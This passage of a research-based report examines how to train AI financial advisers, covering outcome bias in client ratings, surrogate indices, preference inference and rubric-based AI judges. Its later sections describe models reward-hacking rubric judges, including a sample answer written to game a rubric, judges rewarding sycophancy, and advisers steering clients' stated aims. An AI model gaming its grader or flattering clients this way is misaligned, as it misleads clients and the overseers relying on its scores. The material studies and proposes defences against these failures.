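Random assignment removes much of this problem. If a company randomly assigns each client to one of two advisers, both groups face the same market, so most of the market's movement cancels out when the company compares them. With a correlation of 0.5, about 4,700 clients in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.43 points after one year. But the market's movement doesn't cancel out if one adviser persuades its clients to take more risk. If they hold 10 percentage points more of their savings in shares, that adviser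 will look 2 points better in a year when shares beat savings accounts by 20 points, however many clients take part.

Training on returns would have the same weakness. Suppose a developer compares pairs of clients and always prefers the advice given to the one who earned more that year. With the same correlation, advice that is better by 1 point a year would win about 53% of the comparisons. Over enough comparisons, training with a small beta could turn that edge into a strong preference for the better advice. In a bull market, though, it would also create a strong preference for the riskier advice.

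### How luck affects clients' ratings

Someone who follows reckless advice and gets lucky is likely to think well of the advice. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 40 people to judge a man who could have either $200 or an 80% chance of $300. The participants rated the quality of his thinking from −30 to 30, giving him an average of 7.5 when he gambled and won, and −6.5 when he made the same gamble and lost. They knew the odds and knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the result, so the result was no evidence of how well he had chosen. Their ratings show outcome bias, which is letting an outcome affect one's judgement of a decision when it has no bearing on the decision's quality.

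Participants also rated a decision higher when the option the man had turned down would have gone badly. So although telling clients what the alternatives earned might have prevented the dishwasher problem, it could make their ratings depend on luck in those alternatives as well as in their own investments.

Outcomes can be legitimate evidence when the person judging a decision doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A client who can't see how an adviser picks funds has some reason to trust the adviser less after a loss. In investing, this loss of trust should usually be small. In the earlier example based on *Money Doctors*, only about 4% of a surprising result reflected skill.

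People show outcome bias even when they think they shouldn't. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, mostly about surgery, seven of the eight participants they asked said that outcomes should not count. Those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well. That experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) found the effect again with 692.

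The bias probably applies to AI advisers too. In an experiment in *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), people rewarded or penalised an agent who had either made a risky investment decision for them or left it to an algorithm. In both cases, the investment's result strongly affected their assessment of the agent.

An adviser may be able to reduce the bias by explaining a decision well. *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* reports that advice could eliminate the bias in people's judgements of their investment decisions when it removed their doubts about whether a decision was good. But people who received advice also reacted more emotionally to bad results, so a client could accept that the advice was sound and still give it a thumbs-down out of disappointment.

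Thumbs ratings also don't record how much a client gained or lost. Suppose a strategy earns 10% in nine years out of ten and loses 60% in the other. Its expected return is 3%, the same as a 3% savings account. If clients give a thumbs-up whenever they have made money over the past year, the strategy will get one 90% of the time. An index fund with an expected return of 9% and a standard deviation of 16 points would get one only about 71% of the time. Training on these ratings would therefore favour the first strategy, despite its lower expected return and occasional 60% loss.

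### Showing clients a range of outcomes

A simulator would have the same problem if it showed each client only one possible future, but it could show many at once. For the client with $6,000 left in a losing share, suppose again that the savings account pays 3%, so the share and the index fund both have an expected return of 9% a year. If returns follow a standard statistical model (lognormal, with each year independent of the last), the chances after five years are as follows.

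| Value after five years | Keep the share | Move to the index fund |
|---|---|---|
| At least $10,000, the price the client paid | 33% | 34% |
| Less than $6,000 | 34% | 12% |
| Less than $3,000 | 6% | less than 0.1% |

The client wants to get back to $10,000, and the fund is as likely as the share to get there, with far less risk of further losses. If the client saw only one simulated future for the share, it would end above today's price about two times out of three, and the client might then thank the adviser who offered reassurance. Seeing the whole range of simulated futures would make it much harder to rate that advice highly.

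The comparison depends on the share and the fund having the same expected return. A client who is certain that the share will recover may reject this assumption, and then the figures won't change the rating. The adviser also mustn't write the summary of the outcomes, because it could use the summary to inflate the client's expectations again.

Liang and colleagues didn't test anything like this, because their shoppers got a definite answer about one product. They acknowledge that a simple query to the simulator may not be enough when consequences happen in several stages, as they do in most financial plans. They also suggest tailoring simulations to each person's tolerance for risk.

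### Scoring the expected loss instead of the actual return

A developer could remove luck from the score altogether by using return loss, which depends on what the client holds, not on what the market does next. When the client moves $2,000 from the losing share to the index fund, return loss falls by about 1 point that day, even if the share then doubles.

This also makes small improvements much easier to detect. If the change in return loss typically varies by 2 points from client to client, an average improvement of 0.43 points would be significant with about 83 clients, since (1.96 × 2 / 0.43)² is about 83. But this precision can be misleading, because adding more clients won't reveal a mistake in the model of expected returns.

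Return loss could also be the outcome that the client sees before rating the advice. The client with the losing share would learn that keeping the current portfolio means forgoing about $315 a year on average, and then rate the adviser who recommended keeping it. The client could still approve, perhaps because the share has sentimental value, but would know roughly what that choice costs.

### Predicting long-term results from short-term measures

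Some goals, such as having enough money in retirement, depend on more than diversification, and it takes decades to see whether they are met. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains how to estimate a long-term effect from several short-term ones. Their method combines a recent experiment, which has no long-term results yet, with older records that include both the short-term measures and the long-term result.

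Researchers use the older records to work out how well the short-term measures predict the long-term result. They then apply this prediction to everyone in the experiment and compare the average prediction for people who received the treatment with the average for people who didn't. The predicted long-term result is the surrogate index. In the simplest version,

long-term effect = sum of (effect on each short-term measure × that measure's weight in the older records)

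Suppose an AI adviser raises the share of clients' purchases going into index funds by 8 percentage points and lowers their yearly turnover by 10 points. In the older records, each extra point in index funds predicts 0.1% more wealth after ten years, and each extra point of turnover predicts 0.05% less. The estimated effect is 8 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.05, or 1.3% more wealth after ten years.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They treated one site, Riverside, as the new experiment and three other sites as the older records. Data from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the programme's long-term effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than if they had waited for the actual results.

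Apart from random assignment or something equivalent, the method needs two assumptions. One is that the treatment affects the long-term result only through the short-term measures. This could fail for an adviser who prepares clients for losses, because the benefit might not appear until a crash five years later, when those clients don't panic and sell. Researchers can't test this assumption with only the two sets of data.

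The other assumption is that the short-term measures predict the long-term result in the same way in both sets of data. People who chose index funds on their own in the past may have been unusually patient. Clients who buy the same funds because an AI adviser suggested them may be quicker to sell in a bad year, and the older records would then make the advice look better than it is.

Using the index to train an adviser is riskier than using it to evaluate one. If the number of funds a client owns predicts good results in the older records, an adviser could learn to recommend ten technology funds that all hold the same companies. That would raise the index without making the client any safer. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, but even one of these could stop predicting those results once a model trains on it.

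A developer could also include clients' ratings among the short-term measures. The older records would then show how much the ratings add to the prediction of long-term wealth, given everything else the developer knows. If they add nothing, their weight in the index would be close to zero.

### Asking the same client again later

A simpler option is to ask for another rating after the client has had time to use the advice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it happens, and again when they open an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation.

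Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart. They changed their rating of trust in the answer for 40 conversations, lowering it for 32. Trust was the only quality whose average rating changed significantly (p = 0.045).

Some participants changed their minds after trying the advice or checking it elsewhere. One confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it had been repealed. Ratings collected after clients have tried or checked the advice would also be useful in finance, because a client may discover within days that an adviser got a tax rule wrong or left out a fee.

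The study is too small to show how often people change their minds, and more than two thirds of the conversations the extension captured were about homework. Being asked again may also have made participants more critical. Gebreegziabher and colleagues can't tell whether the later ratings reflect better judgement or hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it has happened. They add that the results of financial commitments often take much longer than two weeks to appear.

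Collecting ratings over months or years would bring back the problem of luck, since clients' satisfaction would probably rise and fall with the market. Clients who lost money might also leave, so later ratings would come mainly from the lucky ones. After a year, a portfolio reflects dozens of conversations as well as the client's own decisions, so it is hard to tell which answers helped. Anderson and colleagues warn that when long-term feedback is this sparse and noisy, training tends to follow more plentiful immediate signals.

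Later ratings would be more reliable if they covered things the client can check, such as whether the fees matched what the adviser had said. A client can answer that correctly regardless of how the investments performed.

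## Inferring what a client wants from choices that contain mistakes

A developer who doesn't trust clients' ratings could study their trades instead. Trades contain mistakes too, so an adviser that copied them would also hold on to losing shares. But a developer with a good account of how investors go wrong might be able to infer a client's aims from their trades and base the advice on those aims. This is difficult because different aims, combined with different mistakes, can produce the same trades.

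### Working backwards from choices

Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. The task is to find a reward that would explain observed behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Most methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. A researcher using such a method would conclude that someone who smokes every day and wishes they could stop wants to smoke.

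Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built systematic mistakes into the model. Their simulated person chooses among actions as follows:

probability of an action ∝ exp(α × value the person expects from it)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and α measures how reliably the person picks whatever looks best to them. The expected value depends on the person's beliefs, which may be false, and on their impatience. A reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where a larger k means more impatience. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person takes $100 today. But if the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, the two feel like $3.23 and $3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum and then changes their mind on day 30.

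The program considers many possible people, each with their own aims, beliefs, impatience and reliability. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out which of them the observed choices point to:

probability of a person, given the choices ∝ probability of the choices, given that person × prior probability of that person

In one test, the simulated person went to a doughnut shop on two trips and a vegetarian café on a third. Counting visits suggests a preference for doughnuts, but on the café trip the person took a longer route that avoided a doughnut shop, as someone avoiding temptation might. The program estimated a 59% chance that the person really preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split.

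Evans and colleagues compared their program with human judges because people are good at reading each other's motives in familiar situations. Investing is a harder case, because a judge who shares a client's belief that fallen shares recover would not see keeping them as a mistake.

Wang and colleagues trained models to copy a simulated investor who feels a loss 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain. A developer could instead estimate that number from a client's choices and set it to 1 when the model gives advice. The copying model would turn down a coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100, while the corrected one would accept it. This correction assumes that feeling losses more strongly than equal gains is a mistake. No published study seems to have tried the correction with an AI financial adviser. The closest work on language models, by Lang and colleagues, adjusts for raters' beliefs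 about things they can't see, but the developer has to know those beliefs already.

### One losing share, three explanations

The client with $6,000 left in a losing share gives up about $315 a year in expected return by keeping the current portfolio. If the client understands this cost and keeps the share anyway, keeping it must seem worth more than $315 to them. If it seems worth $400, the client might expect a recovery that the evidence doesn't support, or might be willing to pay $400 to avoid turning a paper loss into a real one.

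The client could also have a good practical reason to keep the shares. In a country where investors can't carry losses forward, a client who expects a taxable gain next year could save $400 by waiting until then to take the $4,000 loss, if the tax rate is 10%. Shares that an employee isn't allowed to sell yet, or that hardly anyone trades, could also be worth keeping for now.

| Why the client keeps the share | Net benefit of keeping it for a year | Suitable advice |
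|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief in a recovery | −$315 | Explain the evidence and recommend selling |
| Dislike of realising a loss | $85 if the dislike counts towards welfare, −$315 if it doesn't | Explain the cost and help the client decide |
| Tax saving next year | $85 | Wait, then sell |

All three explanations predict that the client will keep the share, so seeing the client keep it does not help to distinguish them. Other behaviour can. Suppose the three are equally likely at first, and the client then buys another $1,000 of the share. If 40% of clients with the mistaken belief would do this, but only 5% of the others would, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the mistaken belief from 33% to 80%. This result is only as reliable as the 40% and 5% figures, which come from the developer's assumptions about how each type of client behaves.

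### Why more data and simpler explanations don't settle it

Without such assumptions, even complete knowledge of a client's behaviour would not be enough to infer what the client wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's false beliefs, biases and errors, and an observer sees only the resulting actions.

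They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is chosen to match, because for any aim there is a possible planner that ignores the aim and produces exactly the actions observed. The client with the losing share could therefore want to become rich, to become poor or to own as many shares with short names as possible. Observing more trades wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the client would do in every situation.

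The uncertainty also limits how safe any advice can be. Suppose selling would make the client $315 better off under one possible aim and $315 worse off under another. Either recommendation risks a $315 mistake, and choosing by coin toss has an expected cost of $157.50 under either aim. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result: whatever a system does, there is a possible aim under which its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) is at least half of the worst regret possible.

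The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The client wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The client wants to do exactly what they do, so they never make mistakes.
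- The client wants the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the worst option.

Any explanation has to reproduce the client's behaviour, and each of these needs little more than a description of it. A developer who treats every trade as a true preference is assuming that clients never make mistakes.

Choosing the simpler explanation can't even tell us whether a client has an aim or its opposite. If we take a sensible account of a client who wants money and pursues it imperfectly, and reverse both the aim and the planner, we get a client who makes the same choices but wants to lose money and is bad at it. The reversal adds little more than two minus signs to the program. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a very strong hand. She may want to win and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him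 win, and think from his confidence that his hand is even better.

Their last step is a conjecture that a sensible explanation is usually more complicated than the absurd ones. They support it by pointing out how much detail an accurate account of human bias needs and how much people disagree about what is rational. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation is very short.

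Inference is still possible. People often agree about each other's motives because they share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as reasonable. Hardly anyone would object to an adviser assuming that clients prefer more money to less, other things being equal. That assumption rules out the explanation that a client wants to be poor, but it doesn't settle whether a dislike of realising losses is a preference to respect or a mistake to correct.

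### Tests that could separate the explanations

An adviser that talks to clients can learn from more than their trades. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the client's only reason for keeping the share.

| Test | Mistaken belief | Dislike of realising a loss | Tax saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how the share will do compared with similar ones | Better | About the same | About the same |
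| Ask what the client would buy with $6,000 in cash | The same share | Something else | Something else |
| Show evidence about how often fallen shares recover | Client sells | Client keeps the share | Client keeps the share |
| Look at similar holdings in a tax-free account | Client keeps them | Client keeps them | Client sells them |

Real clients may have more than one reason for keeping a share. Suppose a mistaken belief makes keeping it seem to be worth $200, and the dislike of realising a loss adds another $200. Only together do they outweigh the $315 cost of keeping the share. If the adviser corrects the belief, the client sells, and it looks as though the belief was the only reason. The adviser might then fail to notice the same dislike when it causes problems with another share.

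Each test also needs its own assumption. Asking about beliefs assumes that clients answer honestly and don't make up a forecast to justify what they have already decided. The cash question assumes that a choice made without thinking about the purchase price is a better guide to the client's aims. That is reasonable for judging future returns, but the purchase price matters for tax.

The strongest evidence of what a client wants would be a choice the client still endorses after hearing a fair explanation of the alternatives. But the adviser writes the explanation, and a persuasive adviser could win endorsement for a bad choice. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related problem in which a system shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. A system scored on satisfying the aims it infers may score higher by giving people aims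 that are easier to satisfy. A developer could reduce this risk by having someone else write the explanation and checking whether the client still agrees a few weeks later.

### Which choices should count

Economists have a similar problem when people choose differently depending on how someone presents the options. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid guessing at hidden aims and rely on the choices that don't conflict. They separate the options from the conditions of choice, such as which option is the default, what order the options come in or when the person decides. One option is better than another for a person if

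the person never chooses the second when the first is available

under any condition that counts. They prove that this rule can't go round in circles, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. It also never declares a choice to be a mistake if the person made it under a condition that counts.

Because the rule is this cautious, it often can't rank two options. Suppose the client keeps the share when the screen shows a $4,000 loss, but chooses a global fund when asked what to do with $6,000 in cash. If both choices count, the rule ranks neither option above the other. To recommend the fund, the adviser has to exclude the first choice. Bernheim and Rangel allow exclusions, for example when a situation confuses or manipulates the person, but they want economists to state and justify them. Here, the adviser could argue that the display makes clients think about a past price that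 doesn't help predict future returns.

Partial answers can still be useful. Suppose a client wants 70% of their savings in shares after a good month and 50% after a bad one, and chooses consistently in any given mood. The rule excludes 20% and 90%, but it doesn't determine which figure from 50% to 70% is best. An adviser could then recommend a figure within that range on other grounds, such as when the client will need the money.

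Under the rule, an option that a client turned down can also still count as the best one. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who picks strawberry jam over any single alternative but buys nothing when faced with thirty jams. Strawberry may still be the best choice for that shopper. Similarly, a saver who stays in cash after seeing thirty funds may have been overwhelmed, and their choice between two funds could be better evidence of what they want.

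This approach is stricter than defining welfare by informed and considered aims, because it keeps a choice based on a false belief unless there is a reason to exclude it. Its advantage is that an adviser can't override clients just by claiming to know what they really want. Bernheim later argued that attempts to infer or measure well-being directly face serious conceptual difficulties.

### Asking clients in advance

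When people make a choice can affect what they choose. Many people want to save more next year but not this month. Bernheim and Rangel note that we can't tell from choices alone which wish to follow. Deciding in advance may avoid a lapse of self-control, but people may not appreciate what they are giving up until the moment comes.

In *Save More Tomorrow (TM)*, Thaler and Benartzi (2004) tested a plan that gives priority to the earlier decision. Employees agree in advance to put part of each pay rise into their pension. Contributions go up with each rise until they reach a limit, and employees can leave the plan at any time. Because each increase comes out of a pay rise, take-home pay doesn't fall.

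At the first company to try the plan, 78% of those offered it joined, and 80% of those who joined were still in it after their fourth pay rise. Participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay over 40 months. Many people will evidently approve of advice to save more if the sacrifice starts later, so a client who rejects advice to save more today may object more to the timing than to the goal.

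Joining is better evidence of what employees wanted than staying, because staying required no action. Chicago Booth's *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis* reports that about three quarters of ordinary automatic enrolment plans start at only 3% of income, and that many employees passively accept this rate even though some would have chosen a higher one. Staying at 3% therefore doesn't show that employees want to save that amount, and the same is true of staying at 13.6%.

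The results also provide little evidence about lifetime wealth. Forty months is a small part of a career, and people can borrow more while they save, or withdraw their pension when they change jobs.

An AI adviser could use the same idea before a client has lost money. When buying shares in a company, the client could agree to move some of the money into a fund whenever those shares exceed 20% of their savings. If the client later wanted to cancel the agreement, the adviser would have two conflicting choices to discuss with them, and could learn more from these than from a single decision to keep the shares.

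### When continued use is misleading

Some clients know that they are acting against their own aims. A person who trades too often may dislike the habit and still open the app every evening. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such a user as two decision-makers. One is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen, while the other plans ahead and decides whether to use the service at all. The paper treats the planner's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a normative assumption.

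Suppose a client reads an AI adviser's trade ideas one at a time. While the client still has a use for them, each idea is worth v on average, and the time it takes is worth W. After each idea, there is a probability q that the client still has a use for more. Once the client has had enough, there is a probability p each time that impulse keeps them reading anyway. Then

ideas read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

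benefit to the client = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p × W/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the useful part of the visit and the second covers the rest. If v is 3 and W is 1, changes to the service have the following effects.

| Version of the service | q | p | Ideas read | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More useful | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
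| More tempting still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

The more useful version doubles the client's benefit and the more tempting one halves it, but both double the number of ideas read, so a developer who looked only at usage couldn't tell them apart. If the developer kept making the service more tempting, usage would climb steadily until p rose above 0.8. The client would then expect to lose by opening the app and would stop using it altogether.

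This can happen even if the developer cares only about clients' welfare, because the error comes from treating use as a sign of benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using small surveys to find out when use and benefit go together. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit up to a point and then falls, the service is probably valuable but too tempting. A developer could also ask clients how long they had meant to stay.

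Surveys like these should help with overtrading that clients regret, but they would do much less for a client who is sure that a losing share will recover. In the model, the planner judges the benefit of the service correctly, whereas even this client's considered view is mistaken.

### Forecasting first and applying the client's aims afterwards

A developer can keep that mistake out of the forecast by training it on market outcomes rather than on clients' approval. Gans argues generally for this kind of separation. The model first learns calibrated probabilities, meaning that events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. A separate rule then uses preferences to turn those probabilities into decisions.

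Suppose the model puts the chance that a share fund will lose value over three years at 20%, and a client is deciding whether to move the money to a savings account. The client should move it if the probability of a fall is at least

cost of moving needlessly / (cost of moving needlessly + cost of staying through a fall)

For someone about to buy a house, staying through a fall might be nine times as harmful as moving needlessly. The threshold for moving is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so this client should move when the forecast chance of a fall is 20%. For a client with decades to invest, the two mistakes might be equally harmful, which gives a threshold of 50%, so this client should stay. The 20% forecast is the same for both clients and doesn't depend on what either of them hopes will happen.

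The alternative is to account for the consequences of forecasting errors during training, by penalising some errors more than others. With unlimited data and computing power, this could lead to the same decisions. In practice, Gans argues, it can do less to teach the model the difference between risky and safe situations, and no later adjustment can supply what the model didn't learn.

Suppose the true chance of a fall is 5% in half of all cases and 55% in the other half. Staying through a fall costs a client $2,000 and moving needlessly costs $1,000, so moving is the better choice only when the chance of a fall is above 33%. A model that can tell the cases apart recommends moving only in the risky half, at an average cost of $275. If training narrows its forecasts to 28% and 32%, it never recommends moving, and the average cost rises to $600.

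Gans proves that, under certain conditions, separation is at least as good for any such decision. The main proof covers yes-or-no outcomes and assumes that the unequal penalties reduce the value of detailed information during training, which isn't true of every weighting that developers use. It also assumes that people can turn a probability into the right decision without effort. Gans cites a study of radiologists who often overrode confident, well-calibrated AI predictions with their own less accurate judgements. When probabilities are hard to use, building the preferences in can work better, although a separate step that turns the forecast into a plain recommendation may give the same benefit without making the forecast worse.

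For the client with the losing share, separation deals with the mistaken belief in a recovery if the forecast is sound and the client accepts it. It also lets the adviser include a tax saving as a known amount. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give the client's dislike of realising a loss. The adviser could ask the client, but in the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, AI advisers were little better than chance at identifying a risk-taking investor's preferences.

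## Rewarding advice by a standard the client does not set

Clients' ratings and trades both bring clients' mistakes into training, even when clients give the ratings later. A developer could instead let a panel of financial experts, an AI judge that applies written principles, or the regulators whose rules already bind human advisers decide which advice to reward. The client with the losing share could then dislike the correction without teaching the model to stop giving it. But these standards contain errors too, and training with a small beta magnifies an expert's bias just as it does a client's.

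### Expert raters

Training on expert ratings works like ordinary RLHF, except that people with financial knowledge compare the answers. The extra expense is worthwhile only if experts would rate answers differently from lay people, and few studies have asked both groups to rate the same answers.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) compared expert and lay ratings of AI advice on abuse that involves technology, such as secretly tracking a partner's phone. Experts judged 22 answers from four AI systems to be perfect. Lay participants rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the perfect answers and the rest. With so few perfect answers, the study could have missed a modest difference. An answer can also be easy to follow without being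 right, so the two groups were partly judging different things. Still, a developer who trained a model on these lay ratings would have learned little about which answers the experts considered perfect.

Experts also often disagree with each other. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated AI answers about companies' financial reports, and in some cases they agreed less than expected by chance. Experts gave more usable verdicts in *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks. Two senior experts independently checked individual claims and criteria, and a third settled their disagreements. An AI evaluator matched the final verdicts about as well as the experts matched each other. The difference between the studies may lie in the questions, since two experts are more likely to agree on whether an answer states a fund's fee correctly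 than on how relevant the whole answer is.

Narrow questions also help with training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used experts' criteria to train a model that finds documents and writes answers from them. The training method compares several answers to the same question and learns from the differences in their scores. With a crude reward, only about 6.5% of these groups had score differences useful for training. Automatic measures of how well the model found documents solved that problem, but only a reward that included the experts' criteria improved the model's performance. AI judges that had never seen those criteria also preferred the resulting answers, so the improvement did not depend on one judge's preferences. However, finding documents is very different from advising a client.

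Experts don't necessarily write the best criteria. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three in-house analysts compared criteria written by experts with criteria that a program had generated with expert guidance. The analysts didn't know which criteria came from which source, and a majority of them preferred the experts' version for only five of the 45 financial questions they reviewed.

### Written principles applied by an AI judge

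Experts can't grade millions of answers, so a developer can write down what good answers should do and have a language model do the grading. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this approach to Constitutional AI, a method in which a fixed set of principles guides training. Many newer versions use a rubric, which is a list of criteria that the judge scores separately. If each criterion scores 1 when an answer meets it and 0 otherwise, then

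reward = sum of (criterion's weight × its score) / sum of weights

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a rubric can reduce sycophancy. The researchers turned Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave, into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. An AI judge ranked answers by the constitution, and the researchers found which weights on the criteria best predicted its rankings.

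When Google's Gemma 3 12B was the judge, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. With two other models as judges, the weight was close to zero or negative. Giving a judge good principles was therefore not enough to stop it from rewarding flattery, but the rubric let the researchers see the unwanted weight and change it.

As an invented example, suppose the fitted weights are 1 for clarity, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for sycophancy. A reassuring reply about the losing share scores 0.8 for clarity, 0.4 for accuracy and 1 for sycophancy, for a weighted total of 1.3. A correcting reply scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0, for a total of 1.15. If the developer changes the weight on sycophancy from 0.3 to −0.3, which requires no new ratings, the reassuring reply's total falls to 0.7 and the correcting reply's stays at 1.15.

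Gaebler and colleagues then trained models with increasingly large penalties on sycophancy. They asked each model to rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The training texts were poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank for written arguments. Some of the gap remained, partly because the judge sometimes failed to detect flattery.

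A judge can rarely identify sycophancy from one answer, because the model may be agreeing with a user who is right. Gaebler and colleagues therefore had the judge compare each answer with the model's answers to the same request without the user's opinion. A developer could test advice about the losing share the same way, by deleting "I want to wait until it gets back to $50" from the request and checking whether the advice changes.

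The models in these experiments learned by imitating the best answers from a fixed set. Ordinary reinforcement learning might produce worse results, because it lets a model search for new ways to score well, including ways to exploit the judge.

Badly chosen principles can also create flattery. In the Meta experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Claude wrote rubrics for values such as supportiveness from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". A model trained with it agreed inappropriately about 6 percentage points more often than one trained with a rubric for the opposite value. Among rubrics for values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. A company could easily include supportiveness in a rubric for financial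 advice without noticing the problem.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sums up a judge's errors in a simple formula:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

As with human raters, averaging the judge's scores removes noise but not bias. If the correction is truly better by 0.1 but the judge adds 0.2 for an agreeable tone, reassurance scores 0.1 higher. With a beta of 0.1, training then raises reassurance from 30% of answers to 54%.

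### A sample rubric for the losing share

A short rubric for the client with 40% of their savings in one company might look like this.

| Criterion | Points | What the answer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification | 30 | Explain that 40% in one company is a large avoidable risk, and suggest a specific change |
| Cost | 20 | Give the yearly fee of any fund it recommends, and mention dealing charges and tax |
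| Fit with stated aims | 25 | Use or ask for the date when the client needs the money, and any other reason for keeping the shares |
| Honest treatment of the client's view | 25 | Acknowledge the wish to wait for $50, and explain that the purchase price doesn't make a recovery more likely |

The following answer would get all 100 points.

> Nobody likes selling at a loss, but the price you paid doesn't make the share any more likely to get back to $50. Your holding is now 40% of your savings, which is a lot to risk on one company. A global index fund has about the same expected return, with much less risk. If you won't need the money for at least five years, I'd move $4,000 into a fund that charges about 0.2% a year. Before selling, I'd check your broker's dealing charge and whether the loss could reduce your tax bill. When will you need the money, and do you have another reason for keeping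 these shares?

The next answer games the rubric.

> Diversification matters, and you're right to think about costs. Holding on avoids dealing charges and fits your goal of getting back to $50. Nobody can promise a recovery, but your patience shows real discipline, and many strong companies take time to bounce back. You could keep your shares for now and look at diversifying when the time feels right.

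A careless judge might give the answer 100 points because it touches on all four criteria, but a careful judge would give it none, because it doesn't explain how much of the client's savings are at risk, suggest a specific change or state any fees. It also treats a return to $50 as an aim, which is the mistake it should correct.

*MetaRubric* (2026) calls this "vacuous credit", meaning that the judge gives a high score for a criterion even though the answer lacks the required content. A developer can look for it with the method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which has a second, stronger judge grade the same answers at regular points during training. If the stronger judge rejects a growing share of the criteria that the training judge marks as met, the model is probably learning to score well with the training judge without meeting the criteria. For the answer above, that share would be four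 out of four. A fixed difference in strictness between the judges can't make the share grow, though the stronger judge may also miss some faults.

Requiring the judge to quote the words that satisfy each criterion would make the rubric harder to game. But the criteria also need some flexibility. A client who can save $400 in tax by waiting until next year to sell should wait, so a plan to sell then counts as a specific change. A rubric that gave points only for selling today would train the adviser to give this client worse advice.

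### Suitability rules as a reward

A program can score some parts of financial advice without a judge, so persuasive wording doesn't affect the score. It can calculate a recommended portfolio's fees, largest holding and return loss, and deduct points for each. It can also reject any recommendation that breaks a rule, such as one against putting money the client needs within two years into shares.

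Robo-advisers already apply suitability rules, and one in India led clients who held few shares to hold more. But no published study seems to have trained a language model on such rules and measured whether its advice improved.

Suitability is a minimum standard, so recommendations of very different quality can meet it. If a fund that charges 2% and a nearly identical one that charges 0.2% both suit the client, they get the same score under the rule. Which one the model recommends then depends on whatever else is in the reward, including client approval.

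The adviser can also influence the facts the rule depends on. It might ask a nervous client, "You're comfortable with some ups and downs, aren't you?" If the client says yes, riskier products will count as suitable. A separate questionnaire would reduce this problem. But people's descriptions of their own attitude to risk are unreliable, and the models Ross and Lo tested already relied on them heavily.

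### What regulators require of AI advice

As of late 2026, the main American and British rules govern what firms do for their clients, whatever technology they use, but do not specify how developers should train models.

| Rule or guidance | Who must follow it | What it means for AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation Best Interest | American brokers | Recommendations must be in the client's best interest, and the broker must not put its own interests first |
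| Fiduciary duty | American investment advisers | The adviser owes clients care and loyalty throughout the relationship |
| FINRA rules and guidance | American brokers | Firms must supervise their use of AI and keep records of its communications |
| Consumer Duty | British financial firms that serve the public | Firms must act to deliver good outcomes, including fair value and communications that customers can understand |
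| Targeted support | British firms with permission to offer it | Suggestions must suit a group of people with similar needs |

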